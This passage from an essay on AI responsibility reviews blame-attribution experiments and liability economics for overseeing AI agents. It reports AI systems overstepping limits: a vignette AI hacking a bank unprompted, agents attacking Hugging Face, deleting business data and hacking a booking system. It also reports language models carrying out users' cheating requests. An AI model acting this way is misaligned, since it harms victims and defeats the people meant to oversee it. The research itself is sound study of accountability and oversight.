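Verifying a result and guaranteeing it need separate labels because different parties may now do them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some of the results, including this one, had Lean certificates, but that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, found the write-up confusing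 and complained that it named earlier works without discussing them. Software had verified the theorem, and OpenAI could guarantee the paper in the sense of correcting it when necessary, but it would be some time before anyone could answer a student's questions about it. A fourth label, for whoever explains the proof, might therefore be worth having.

When a human and a model make a discovery together, as in the minimum cut paper, the labels can't show how much each contributed. Editors also can't easily check who had an idea. Khanna, Putterman and Song could have left out GPT-6.2 Astra's role, and the next team could do the same, since it has more to gain from claiming a discovery than from claiming only to have verified one. If verifying results earns too little credit, people may do less of it. A company that sells a model benefits from every paper that lists the model as a discoverer,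 which is a reason to have someone outside the company confirm the model's role.

The labels would apply fairly clearly to the laboratory's molecule. The agent is the discoverer. If the chemist repeated the old toxicity tests and confirmed that the batch had been contaminated, she is the verifier and has earned her place on the paper. The director, or whoever signs for the laboratory, is the guarantor. If nobody repeated the tests, the verifier line would be blank, and anyone considering giving the drug to patients ought to know that.

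## Whether people keep cause and blame apart: the experiments

A journal can label separately who had an idea and who answers for it, but readers may still confuse the two. Jurors, managers who discipline staff, and voters who decide what to demand of AI companies could make the same mistake. If jurors go easier on the laboratory once they hear that its agent chose which folder to delete, the split view will fail in practice even if the reasoning behind it is sound. Psychologists have tested how people make such judgments, mostly by giving them short stories and asking for ratings.

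### A request to make money quickly

The most detailed evidence comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), which reports five studies with British and American participants recruited online. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" and says nothing about crime. The system decides that hacking is the best option and breaks into hundreds of accounts, which costs a bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated Henry and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100 for how far each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

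The 50 people in the first study rated the AI much more causal than Henry (80.4 against 42.2) and much more blameworthy (78.4 against 45). They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the loss. About a quarter of their written explanations mentioned intention or foresight, and a fifth mentioned autonomy.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much Henry decided. When he told the AI to get the money by infiltrating the bank, the order reversed, and participants rated him as both more causal and more blameworthy than the AI. This fits Hart and Honoré's idea that we treat a free and deliberate act as the cause. In the version that gave the AI the most freedom, Henry only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI decided for itself to seek money and influence. The ratings were almost the same as when Henry had asked for money, so once the AI had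 chosen the means, it made no measurable difference that it had chosen the goal too. Henry still received 49 points of blame for a conversation in which he had asked for nothing. (Participants disagreed widely about him, so that average hides many very high and very low ratings.)

In the third study, the AI gave the instructions and Henry did the hacking. People blamed him much more than they had blamed the AI in the same position. When the AI only told him to make money and he chose to hack the bank, he got 94 points of blame, whereas the AI had received 74 for the same choice. When he followed an explicit order to hack, he got 87, whereas the AI had received 47. Following orders seems to reduce blame far more for an AI (27 points) than for a person (7 points).

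| Story | Henry: cause / blame | AI: cause / blame | Developer: cause / blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for money (first study) | 42 / 45 | 80 / 78 | – |
| Henry orders the hacking | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | – |
| Henry asks for money for a campaign | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | – |
| AI chooses both goal and means | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | – |
| AI orders the hacking, Henry does it | 84 / 87 | 56 / 57 | – |
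| AI asks for money, Henry chooses hacking | 93 / 94 | 27 / 26 | – |
| Henry orders the hacking, developer knew of the risk | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| Henry asks for money, developer tested too little | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| Henry orders the hacking, AI has two parts | 89 / 93 | Language model 52 / 48; acting tool 57 / 50 | – |
| Henry asks for money, AI has two parts | 25 / 28 | Language model 69 / 70; acting tool 78 / 79 | – |

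### A developer enters the story

The fourth study added the company that had built the AI. In one version, the company released the system to beat its competitors even though tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, the company had not tested the system properly. Participants gave the company about 80 points for both cause and blame in each version. When Henry had only asked for money, they blamed the company more than they blamed the AI.

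Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer in the fourth study lowered the ratings of Henry but not those of the AI. When Henry had only asked for money, his ratings were about 13 points lower than in the second study, while the AI's were five or six points lower, which could be chance. They infer that a new human in the story affects only how people judge the other humans. The data are too weak to support this, because the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The second study also mentioned Henry's campaign, which the fourth left out. The first study left it out too, so it is a better comparison, and Henry's ratings fell from that baseline by only four points for cause and nine for blame. But in the fourth study he left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, which should have increased his blame.

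The fifth study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Henry asked only for money, his blame rating fell to 28, 17 points lower than in the first study and 22 lower than in the second. His conduct hadn't changed, and participants could rate everyone as highly as they liked. This is the most worrying result for the split view, because a defendant's lawyer could use it by describing the software in more detail. But when Henry ordered the hacking, dividing the AI made no significant difference to his blame.

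### What the ratings say about the split view

In these studies, ratings of cause and blame moved together. With one exception, a party's two ratings differed by about seven points at most. The exception was the AI that followed Henry's order in the second study, which participants rated 62 for cause and 47 for blame. The gap shrank to five points when the fourth study used the same order.

People evidently don't separate the two questions without prompting, but that doesn't show that they blame Henry less *because* they see the AI as the cause. A man who orders an attack on a bank has done something wrong, while a man who asks for money has at most been vague, so the second man deserves less blame on any view, including the split view. To isolate the effect of causal credit, an experiment would have to keep everyone's conduct the same and change only the description of the model. The fifth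 study comes close, but its participants were recruited separately from those in the second study and were, on average, more than seven years older.

Carro and Lagnado also didn't ask who should pay. People might give an AI 78 points of blame and still expect a company to compensate the bank, just as the parent in the greenhouse example pays without being blamed for the child's temper.

They suggest that their results count against the responsibility gap, since people went on holding humans causally responsible for what an autonomous system did. But Matthias claimed that nobody could *fairly* be held responsible, and he could be right even if people blame the developer, because their blame could be unfair. The developer in this story was at fault for its poor testing, which is a better reason to reject his conclusion than the ratings are.

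Other studies suggest that people blame humans more readily when those humans have some authority over the system. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owner. Henry neither owned nor built the AI, which may be why he received so little blame. But in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who read about an AI behaving badly often faulted the user for continuing the conversation, and one pointed out that "You can always just walk away". Others blamed the programmer.

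### Changing the description and nothing else

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to the experiment needed to test the split view. They gave each of 122 American students one of two accounts of the same events, in which a dangerous home cure for a cold, recommended by a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I., put several people in hospital and killed one. One account presented the chatbot as the doer, which "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other presented it as an instrument of the company that made it.

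Students gave the company 72 out of 100 points for responsibility in the first account, which named the model as the doer, and 69 in the second. If naming the model protected its maker, the first score should have been lower. The chatbot received 50 and 49. An analysis that accounted for students' experience with AI did find that the first wording slightly reduced the company's responsibility. But this effect was stronger among students with more experience, while only those with less experience gave the chatbot more responsibility. If students had been moving blame from the company to the chatbot, both changes should have appeared in the same people. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect, but it gives little reason to expect a large one.

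Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, changed how human the AI seemed. The stories drew on real incidents, such as a hospital algorithm that put senior staff ahead of frontline doctors for COVID-19 vaccines. For some participants, Joo gave the AI a name, hobbies and a dog. This made people see more of a mind in it and blame it more. Whether they also blamed the company less depended on how Joo asked:

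- In an experiment with 101 people who had to divide 100% of the responsibility, the humanlike AI's share rose from about 6% to 10%, and the company's fell from 29% to 23%.
- In an experiment with 163 people who rated each party separately, the AI's rating rose too, but the company's didn't fall. If anything it went up slightly.

Because the shares had to add up to 100%, a bigger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. The drop in the company's share may therefore reflect this constraint more than sympathy for the company, and it barely reached statistical significance on a one-tailed test. The constraint is realistic, though, because many American juries have to divide fault in percentages. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the AI always received the smallest share. People who now work with agents every day might give it more.

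### The driver and the warning system

An earlier experiment casts doubt on the simple remedy of having everyone call the model a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) told 746 people about a driver at a junction in poor visibility as another car approached. An AI assistant in the car was either switched off or helping the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants gave ratings from −100 to 100.

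Participants described the assistant as a tool but gave it a share of the responsibility. After a crash, the driver's responsibility rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been on, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, having the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137. An active assistant was rated 86 points more responsible for a success than for a failure, while the driver's rating hardly depended on the outcome. Ratings of cause followed the same pattern. So Ferguson could persuade the public to call agents tools and still find that jurors treat those agents as partly responsible.

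Longin and colleagues then replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device in a study of 194 people and concluded that responsibility is shared only when AI is involved. But the driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the device was on, so some of the leniency towards the driver may come from having any help at all.

People were much more willing to credit the assistant than to blame it, which counts against the idea that they use AI mainly as a scapegoat. The AI in Henry's story did receive heavy blame, but it had committed a crime on its own initiative, whereas the assistant had only given advice.

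### Robin's blog post

If people readily credit the AI, its user may lose credit without losing any blame, as the credit–blame asymmetry predicts. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested this in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. The 1,802 participants, in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, each read one version of a story about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. The post turns out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Robin wrote it by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model personalised by training it on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

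Robin got less credit for a useful post from a standard model than for one written by hand, by 25 points in the United States, 19 in Britain and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.) Personalising the model restored most of the lost credit. It added 18 points in the United States and Singapore and 14 in Britain, which left Robin with about as much credit as for writing by hand. In China it added only five points, which could be due to chance. One British participant said Robin can take much of the credit if the model learned from Robin's work.

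By contrast, using a model made no significant difference to how much participants in the United States and China blamed Robin for the disinformation. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more when Robin used one. Personalisation made no clear difference to blame, except for a small increase in China that disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' attitudes to technology.

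This is the most encouraging result for the split view. A model wrote the harmful text, and people blamed the human who published it at least as much as if no model had been involved. Robin, unlike Henry, was obviously careless. But Earp and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate the model or say who had caused the harm, so we can't tell whether participants saw the model as the author and blamed Robin anyway, or saw Robin as the author. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, when such models were new to many participants, and nobody appears to have repeated it directly since.

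In *Timing Matters* (2025), participants came up with ideas for a piece of writing, either with a language model from the start or alone at first and with the model later. Those who used it from the start gave themselves less credit for the ideas (an average of 3.4 against 4.3) and the model more (5.4 against 4.2). So the loss of credit found in judgments about fictional strangers also appears when people judge themselves. No comparable experiment seems to have asked people to accept blame for something their own AI agent did.

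### The reviewer who only confirms

Robin had full control over whether to publish, but overseers often lack that kind of control. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults a story about a legal recommendation that had overlooked mitigating evidence. When the AI only searched documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 and the AI's at 2.0. When the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural mistakes, the reviewer's rating fell to 3.9 and the AI's rose to 4.8.

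Participants may have blamed the reviewer less because a machine was involved, or they may have been fair to someone with less authority and fewer chances to step in. Liu and Li stress that their experiment can't separate these explanations. For the split view, the question is whether participants held the institution responsible instead, since it had reduced the reviewer's job to a formality. The study can't settle this because it didn't measure how participants judged the institution.

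### Mock jurors

All these studies differ from a real trial. Participants read a few paragraphs in which the facts are certain, then give ratings on sliders for little or no pay. Jurors hear days of disputed evidence, receive instructions on the law and have to agree with one another on a verdict that costs somebody money. Most of the participants also came from online panels, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than the average juror.

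Nguyen, Xu and colleagues partly closed this gap in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). They taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests for fault, then asked them to divide the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. In one of their four cases, which closely resembles the laboratory's, an AI deletes business data from a shared server after the victim has ignored two emails recommending backups.

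About 36% of the participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and saw no separate fault in the company that deployed it. The researchers then told everyone that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. A judge who accepted the split view would say roughly the same thing. One participant reasoned as the view's defenders would hope: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

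In 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault, people moved part of its share to the victim or the user instead of moving all of it to the company. In 26 of those, the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three people first assigned the same shares of fault: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company, which raised the company's share to 55%. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, which left the company with 47%. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

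Some of these changes may only be second thoughts, since no comparison group divided the fault twice without the new instruction. The participants also didn't deliberate, and no real victim depended on their answers. Even so, the result suggests a weakness in rules like California's AB 316. Jurors can still think that an AI acted autonomously even if its company is barred from arguing that it did, and taking the AI off the verdict form doesn't ensure that jurors will assign its share of the fault to the company.

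Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, which would let a victim collect the full award from any one of them. This would help when fault shifts from the AI to a user who can't pay. It wouldn't help in the 23 judgments where fault shifted only to the victim, because the victim's own share reduces the award. American law adds an employee's share of the fault to the employer's. A court could treat an AI the same way, by letting jurors assign it a share and then adding that share to the deployer's. The participant who put 65% on the AI and nothing on the company would then have made the company liable for 65%.

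Jurors who knew about such a rule might change their percentages to get the result they wanted. The last stage of the experiment is somewhat reassuring. After the researchers explained how certain liability rules would turn the percentages into money, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold at which the amount would jump, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only about rules without a threshold.

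## What the split does to the incentive to oversee

The people around an AI agent decide how carefully to check its work before any damage happens, whereas jurors divide fault afterward. That earlier decision probably depends on what people expect to gain or lose. A small calculation suggests that even if everyone accepted the split view, this would settle very little about whether anybody had a good reason to oversee the laboratory's agent well, because "people are accountable" doesn't specify which people, for how much of the harm, or with what power over the agent.

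### One task and one check

Suppose a task is worth 100 to the laboratory, in any currency. If nobody checks the agent's plan, there is a 5% chance that it will cause harm of 1,000, for instance by destroying a client's records. A check takes 10 worth of the chemist's time and effort and cuts the chance to 1%. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size) is 50 without a check and 10 with one. Checking is worth doing because it reduces expected harm by 40 for 10 worth of effort, which raises the task's net value from 50 to 80.

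The chemist also weighs the effort of checking, which is equivalent to a loss of 10 for her. If she bears all the harm, checking saves her 40, so she checks. If she bears 20% of it, checking saves her only 8, so she doesn't. She breaks even at a 25% share, where checking saves her 10.

These sums don't depend on who the author is, so the chemist will do the same thing whether people call the agent an author or a tool, unless the description changes her share of the harm. The description did change the shares some of the mock jurors assigned, and they moved the AI's fault onto the user.

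### More tasks than anyone can check

Checking helps only if the chemist has time to do it properly. At six minutes each, she can check 80 tasks in an eight-hour day. If the laboratory runs 800 tasks a day, she has 36 seconds for each. Suppose a check that short catches nothing. The chance of harm is then 5% whether she looks or not, so liability gives her no reason to look, however large it is, and affects only whether she takes the job. If she has to bear all the harm, her expected liability is 50 per task, and she would want at least that much extra pay for each one. The people most likely to accept less are those who don't understand the risk or have nothing to lose, so the laboratory ends up with a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for harm but can't prevent it.

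Liability would work better on the director, who decides how many tasks the agent runs. If the laboratory is liable for the harm, the director has a reason to hire more chemists or slow the agent down. Even one chemist could do some good by checking 80 tasks properly and ignoring the other 720, although this might be hard to justify to a client whose records went unchecked.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the same problem in medicine. An imaging model may help a clinician read each scan, but if the hospital uses it to increase her caseload, she has less time to exercise the same formal responsibility. The essay also cites reports that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It proposes measuring "accountability elasticity", or how much an institution's capacity to explain, stop and correct decisions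 grows as it makes more of them. For a hospital that reads a hundred times as many scans, this means asking who reviews the extra ones and who could halt the system. The essay makes a good case that people can be formally responsible for decisions they don't really oversee, but it gives no data on clinicians and can't show how often this happens.

Software companies have better evidence because they record every review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been in early 2025, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones had not risen.

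Each reviewer's load doubled because the total number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer looked at rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

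The steady share of changes that were reversed doesn't establish that the missing reviews were unnecessary, though a check may save much less for routine changes than it does in the laboratory's case. He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. They also estimate that each developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals as before, since the total number of changes grew. They didn't measure what a reviewer stood to lose from a bad approval, so their study is evidence about volume, not liability.

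Other projects show a similar pattern. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), humans reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. For people who run whole fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, though it was only about half in early 2024, before such agents were common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the accepted changes that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

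### The power to say no

So far the chemist could only decide whether to check. Suppose she can also block a task, which costs her nothing but means the laboratory loses the task's value of 100. Her choice now depends on her share of that value as well as her share of the harm.

| Her share of the harm | Her share of the value | If she blocks | If she approves unchecked | If she checks and approves | What she does |
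|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | −50 | −20 | Blocks |
| 100% | 30% | 0 | −20 | 10 | Checks and approves |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 10 | 8 | Approves unchecked |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 15 | 17 | Checks and approves |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 50 | 80 | Checks and approves |

A chemist who bears all the harm and gets none of the value will block every task, and each refusal wastes a net 80. Approving a checked task leaves her 20 worse off, so she needs more than 20% of the value to gain from approving it. A fixed salary doesn't help, because she receives it whether she approves or blocks. A bonus for each approval helps only if she also bears enough of the harm. If she gets 20% of the value and bears 20% of the harm, she approves every task without checking it.

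How the split view affects oversight depends on who controls the agent and who shares the gains. This is a reason to separate public honour from pay and profit. If the laboratory announces that its agent discovered the molecule, the agent gets the honour, but the laboratory still owns the patent and the chemist can still receive her bonus, so everyone has the same reason to check the agent's work as before.

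In academic research, however, recognition is a large part of the reward. A mathematician who vouches for a model's proof but gets no credit for verifying it is in the same position as the chemist in the table's top row, and she would be better off refusing the job.

### Keeping the successes and disowning the failures

A firm could also claim its model's successes as its own work and blame the model for the failures. If everyone accepted this, the firm would get all the value and bear none of the harm. An unchecked task would then be worth 100 to it and a checked task only 90, so it would never check. It would also take on tasks that aren't worth doing even with a check. If a task is worth 15 and the check and the remaining harm come to 20, the firm would still gain 15 by doing it unchecked.

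The excuse only has to succeed more than three times in four to stop the firm from checking, since checking pays only if the firm bears at least a quarter of the harm. California's AB 316 is aimed at this sort of excuse. The split view doesn't support it either, because on that view the firm takes the costs along with the profits. A firm that keeps the profits and sheds the costs has less reason to oversee the model, even if it is right about what the model did.

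People may also become less scrupulous when they can profit from a result without choosing the means. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in 13 experiments. In the basic one, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a higher number than they had seen paid more. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

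- Of the people who reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.
- Of those who had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 6", about 75% asked for honest reports.
- Of those who chose a set of examples for training the program, about 50% chose the honest set.
- Of those who set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy.

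The results were similar in a second experiment, with 801 people, in which delegating was optional. With the dial, people could ask for cheating without saying how to do it. The 15% probably overstates the dishonesty, since the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and some people may have thought a middle setting was a reasonable compromise.

When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as users of today's agents do, about a quarter asked for cheating, and they asked machines for it no more often than they asked humans. But the machines complied more often. Across the die-roll task and a similar one about evading tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although obeying paid them more. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% to 95%. A blunt prohibition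 at the end of the user's instruction worked best against this, but someone has to write one for each kind of task. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

For oversight, the important finding may be that a human subordinate often acts as a second check on the person giving the orders, and a laboratory loses that check when it replaces the subordinate with an obedient model. The experiments say less about accountability. The die-roll payments included no penalty for cheating, so Köbis and colleagues measured how people restrain themselves when nobody will hold them to account. A natural next experiment would keep the dial and fine people for what the program did. (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people treated a language model about as generously when another player had chosen to delegate to it as when it took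 over at random. But that concerns the people who deal with a delegated machine, and not those who do the delegating.)

### One loss and several parties

The deletion at PocketOS involved four companies. Suppose five parties could each have made the check and they divide the harm equally, so each bears 200. Checking would save a party 8 but cost it 10, so nobody checks. More generally, when *n* parties share a loss equally, each will take only the precautions that save the group at least *n* times what they cost.

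*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows that, under fairly general conditions, no rule for dividing the whole of a team's output, or its loss, gives every member a reason to make the best effort. Each of the *n* members chooses how much effort to put into a joint project, and the others can see only the total output.

In the proof, a member's effort is at its best level when a little more would cost as much as it adds to output. She will choose that level only if she receives everything she adds. But if every member receives one more unit for each extra unit of output, the team has to pay out *n* units for each extra unit it produces. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the paper, points out that this argument covers only rules without sudden jumps, and supplies a proof for the rest. Since nobody can see who slacked, a shortfall must reduce every member's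 pay enough to deter her. Total pay would then have to fall by about *n* times the lost output, but it can fall only by the lost output itself.

The theorem doesn't apply to the laboratory's check because the check is all or nothing, so making one party liable for more than a quarter of the harm is enough to motivate it. Many precautions are matters of degree, such as how long to test a model or how closely to read a log, and the theorem does apply to those. Joint and several liability doesn't solve this problem if the party that pays the victim can recover shares from the others.

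Holmstrom's solution is to stop requiring that the members' payments add up to what the team produces. An outsider promises each member a bonus if the team reaches its target and keeps the money if it doesn't. The equivalent in liability is to charge each of the five parties the full 1,000, with 1,000 going to the victim and 4,000 to the state. Each party would then have a good reason to make sure that someone had checked. But the parties would also be too cautious. They would refuse a checked task worth 50, even though its net value is 30, because together they would expect to pay 50 in liability plus 10 for the check. The solution also assumes that people don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that it can fail when they do, and that a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one member, sometimes succeeds without any money leaving the team.

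Managers usually name one person as responsible. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, ask when this works. In their model, a boss sees only whether the team succeeded and doesn't want to blame anyone who wasn't really responsible for a failure. If the boss declares the whole team responsible and it fails, the boss can't tell who should have taken charge and so blames nobody. The members foresee this and make no effort. Naming one person solves the problem, but only if the boss cannot blame the others. That person must also be able to get help from the rest of the team and must share the rewards with everyone whose help was essential.

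This advice shields everybody but one person, which is nearly the opposite of Holmstrom's solution of punishing everybody. The difference comes mostly from the boss's scruples about punishing people without knowing who slacked. A court that applies strict liability can make people pay without asking who slacked, so it can punish several of them. A court that looks for fault is more like the scrupulous boss. In either case, naming the chemist won't help if she can't make the director slow the agent down.

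### Defendants who cannot pay

Many companies, like a chemist, can't pay for a disaster. Economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how this affects safety. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make her liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make her liable for $30,000, since she loses everything either way. So if the start-up running the agent has assets of only 200, it is in the same position as an overseer who bears 20% of the harm. It doesn't check, because checking would save it only 8, which is less than checking costs.

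The problem is less severe under negligence, provided that courts can tell whether a defendant was careful. Suppose a start-up has assets of 220 and a check costs 10. Under strict liability, checking lowers its chance of losing the 220 from 5% to 1%, which saves it 8.8 on average, so it doesn't check. Under negligence, checking frees it from liability altogether, which saves it 5% of 220, or 11, so it does check. A start-up with assets below 200 won't check under either rule.

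Compulsory insurance is a remedy only if the insurer can see whether its client checks. If it can, it will charge 10 for each checked task and 50 for each unchecked one, and the client will check. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured client has no reason to check. Insurance can then reduce checking, because an uninsured start-up with assets of 300 would have checked under strict liability to save 12. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. The alternative is to require firms to hold enough assets to pay for an accident. That would exclude the start-up with 300, even though it would have checked the task and could easily have afforded the expected harm of 10.

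Lawmakers can also extend liability to a richer party that controls the poorer one, as the law does with employers. The best economic argument for making the laboratory answer for the chemist's oversight is that the laboratory has more to lose and can give her more time. The same argument supports making developers answer for poorly funded deployers, but only as far as a developer can influence what its customers do.

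### When nobody can see the checking

A negligence rule depends on courts being able to tell whether anyone took care, but oversight is hard to observe afterwards. Suppose the laboratory can pay damages in full, but a client whose records are gone can prove a missing check only one time in ten. Skipping the check then costs the laboratory 5 on average, while making the check costs 10, so the laboratory skips it. Under strict liability, checking saves the laboratory 40 whether or not anyone finds out about the check.

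A court may also mistake the appearance of checking for an actual check. If clicking an "approve" button costs 1 and satisfies the judge, a laboratory that fears a finding of negligence will click the button instead of checking. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company would look like proper oversight on paper. Under strict liability, the laboratory gains nothing from the click, because it prevents no harm.

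Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from what happened. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that a judge may find fault without examining the software when a self-driving car runs a red light. A deleted folder makes it harder to infer that nobody read the plan, because even checked tasks go wrong 1% of the time.

The two rules also differ in which tasks they lead people to take on. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) distinguishes this choice of activities from the care people take. On the earlier task worth only 15, a careful laboratory under negligence spends 10 on the check, pays nothing for the remaining harm and gains 5. Its clients bear an expected 10, for a combined loss of 5. Strict liability would make the laboratory turn the task down.

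But suppose the task is worth 100 and 85 of that goes to patients, who get a better drug. The laboratory's own gains and losses are the same as before, so strict liability makes it refuse a task with a net value of 80, while negligence lets it go ahead. Strict liability is therefore better when outsiders bear most of the harm, but negligence can be better when outsiders get most of the benefits. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. That reluctance makes sense if the benefits do spread widely, but it means victims have to prove that somebody didn't check.

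### Liability or rules in advance

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent also refused to give AI companies a "liability shield" and said that OpenAI's management was responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face and that the companies could slow down whenever they liked.

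There are good reasons to hold developers liable. They know more than any regulator about how their models behave, and liability lets them look for the cheapest precaution themselves. It also makes the party that gets much of the value pay for the harm, in line with the recommendation in the table. However, developers don't control every precaution. A developer that pays for every deleted folder can train its model to ask before deleting, but it can't make the laboratory keep backups.

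Bessent imagined an employee of an AI company warning of a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event" while the company asked to be free of liability. His own example is difficult for the argument because no court would be left to award damages after such an event. In a lesser disaster, a developer can lose no more than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the harm exceeds them.

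Very small harms are a problem too. Axios describes an Australian whose agent, when asked to get him into a sold-out fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Hardly anyone would sue over a fitness class, so whoever was at fault would bear almost none of the harm, even if the same thing happened to thousands of people.

Rules set in advance can deal with both. A regulator can require tests, limits on an agent's permissions or a working off switch before any harm occurs, and can fine a company for thousands of trivial intrusions at once. Pringle reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to help make safety standards legally binding, and that OpenAI's, Sam Altman, has also called for government guardrails. Senator Josh Hawley called for new regulation at the Senate hearing on rogue agents, which put him at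 odds with the White House, according to Roll Call.

Shavell identified two limits of such rules. The regulator has to know which precautions work, and a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it will still take on too many risky tasks. With AI, the useful precautions may change every few months. If a rule required a human to approve each action, a company could also comply easily by having someone glance at each one for 36 seconds. Shavell thought it best to combine remedies, and that seems right here. Liability can cover ordinary losses that firms can pay for, while advance rules cover disasters and harms too small to sue over.

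The main worry about both is that they make people too cautious, like the chemist who blocks everything or a laboratory that refuses a drug project because patients would get most of the benefit. Nobody sues over a drug that was never developed, so this loss is easy to overlook. Reducing liability for everyone would also weaken the reason to check. It would be better to give the people who give approval a share of the benefit, or to protect those who can show that they took proper care.

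### What the records have to show

Showing that somebody took care requires records. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix the harm, according to Stanciuc, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack on Hugging Face. But an ordinary log may not show who wrote an entry, what order the entries were made in, or whether any are missing, and every party has a reason to dispute it once money is at stake.

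*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a record for such disputes. Each person or program in a group signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. The system then seals the messages in batches so anyone can detect a later change. After an accident, it discards the commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then reruns the events without each remaining command, or combination of commands, to see whether the harm would still have happened.

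If removing one command would have prevented the harm, its author gets a responsibility grade of 1. If either of two commands was enough to cause the harm, so that preventing it would have required removing both, each author gets a half. The grades are not shares, so they needn't add up to 1. Failures to act also count, such as a supervisor's failure to send a required stop order. The report lists duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can show that someone broke a rule and that this made no difference.

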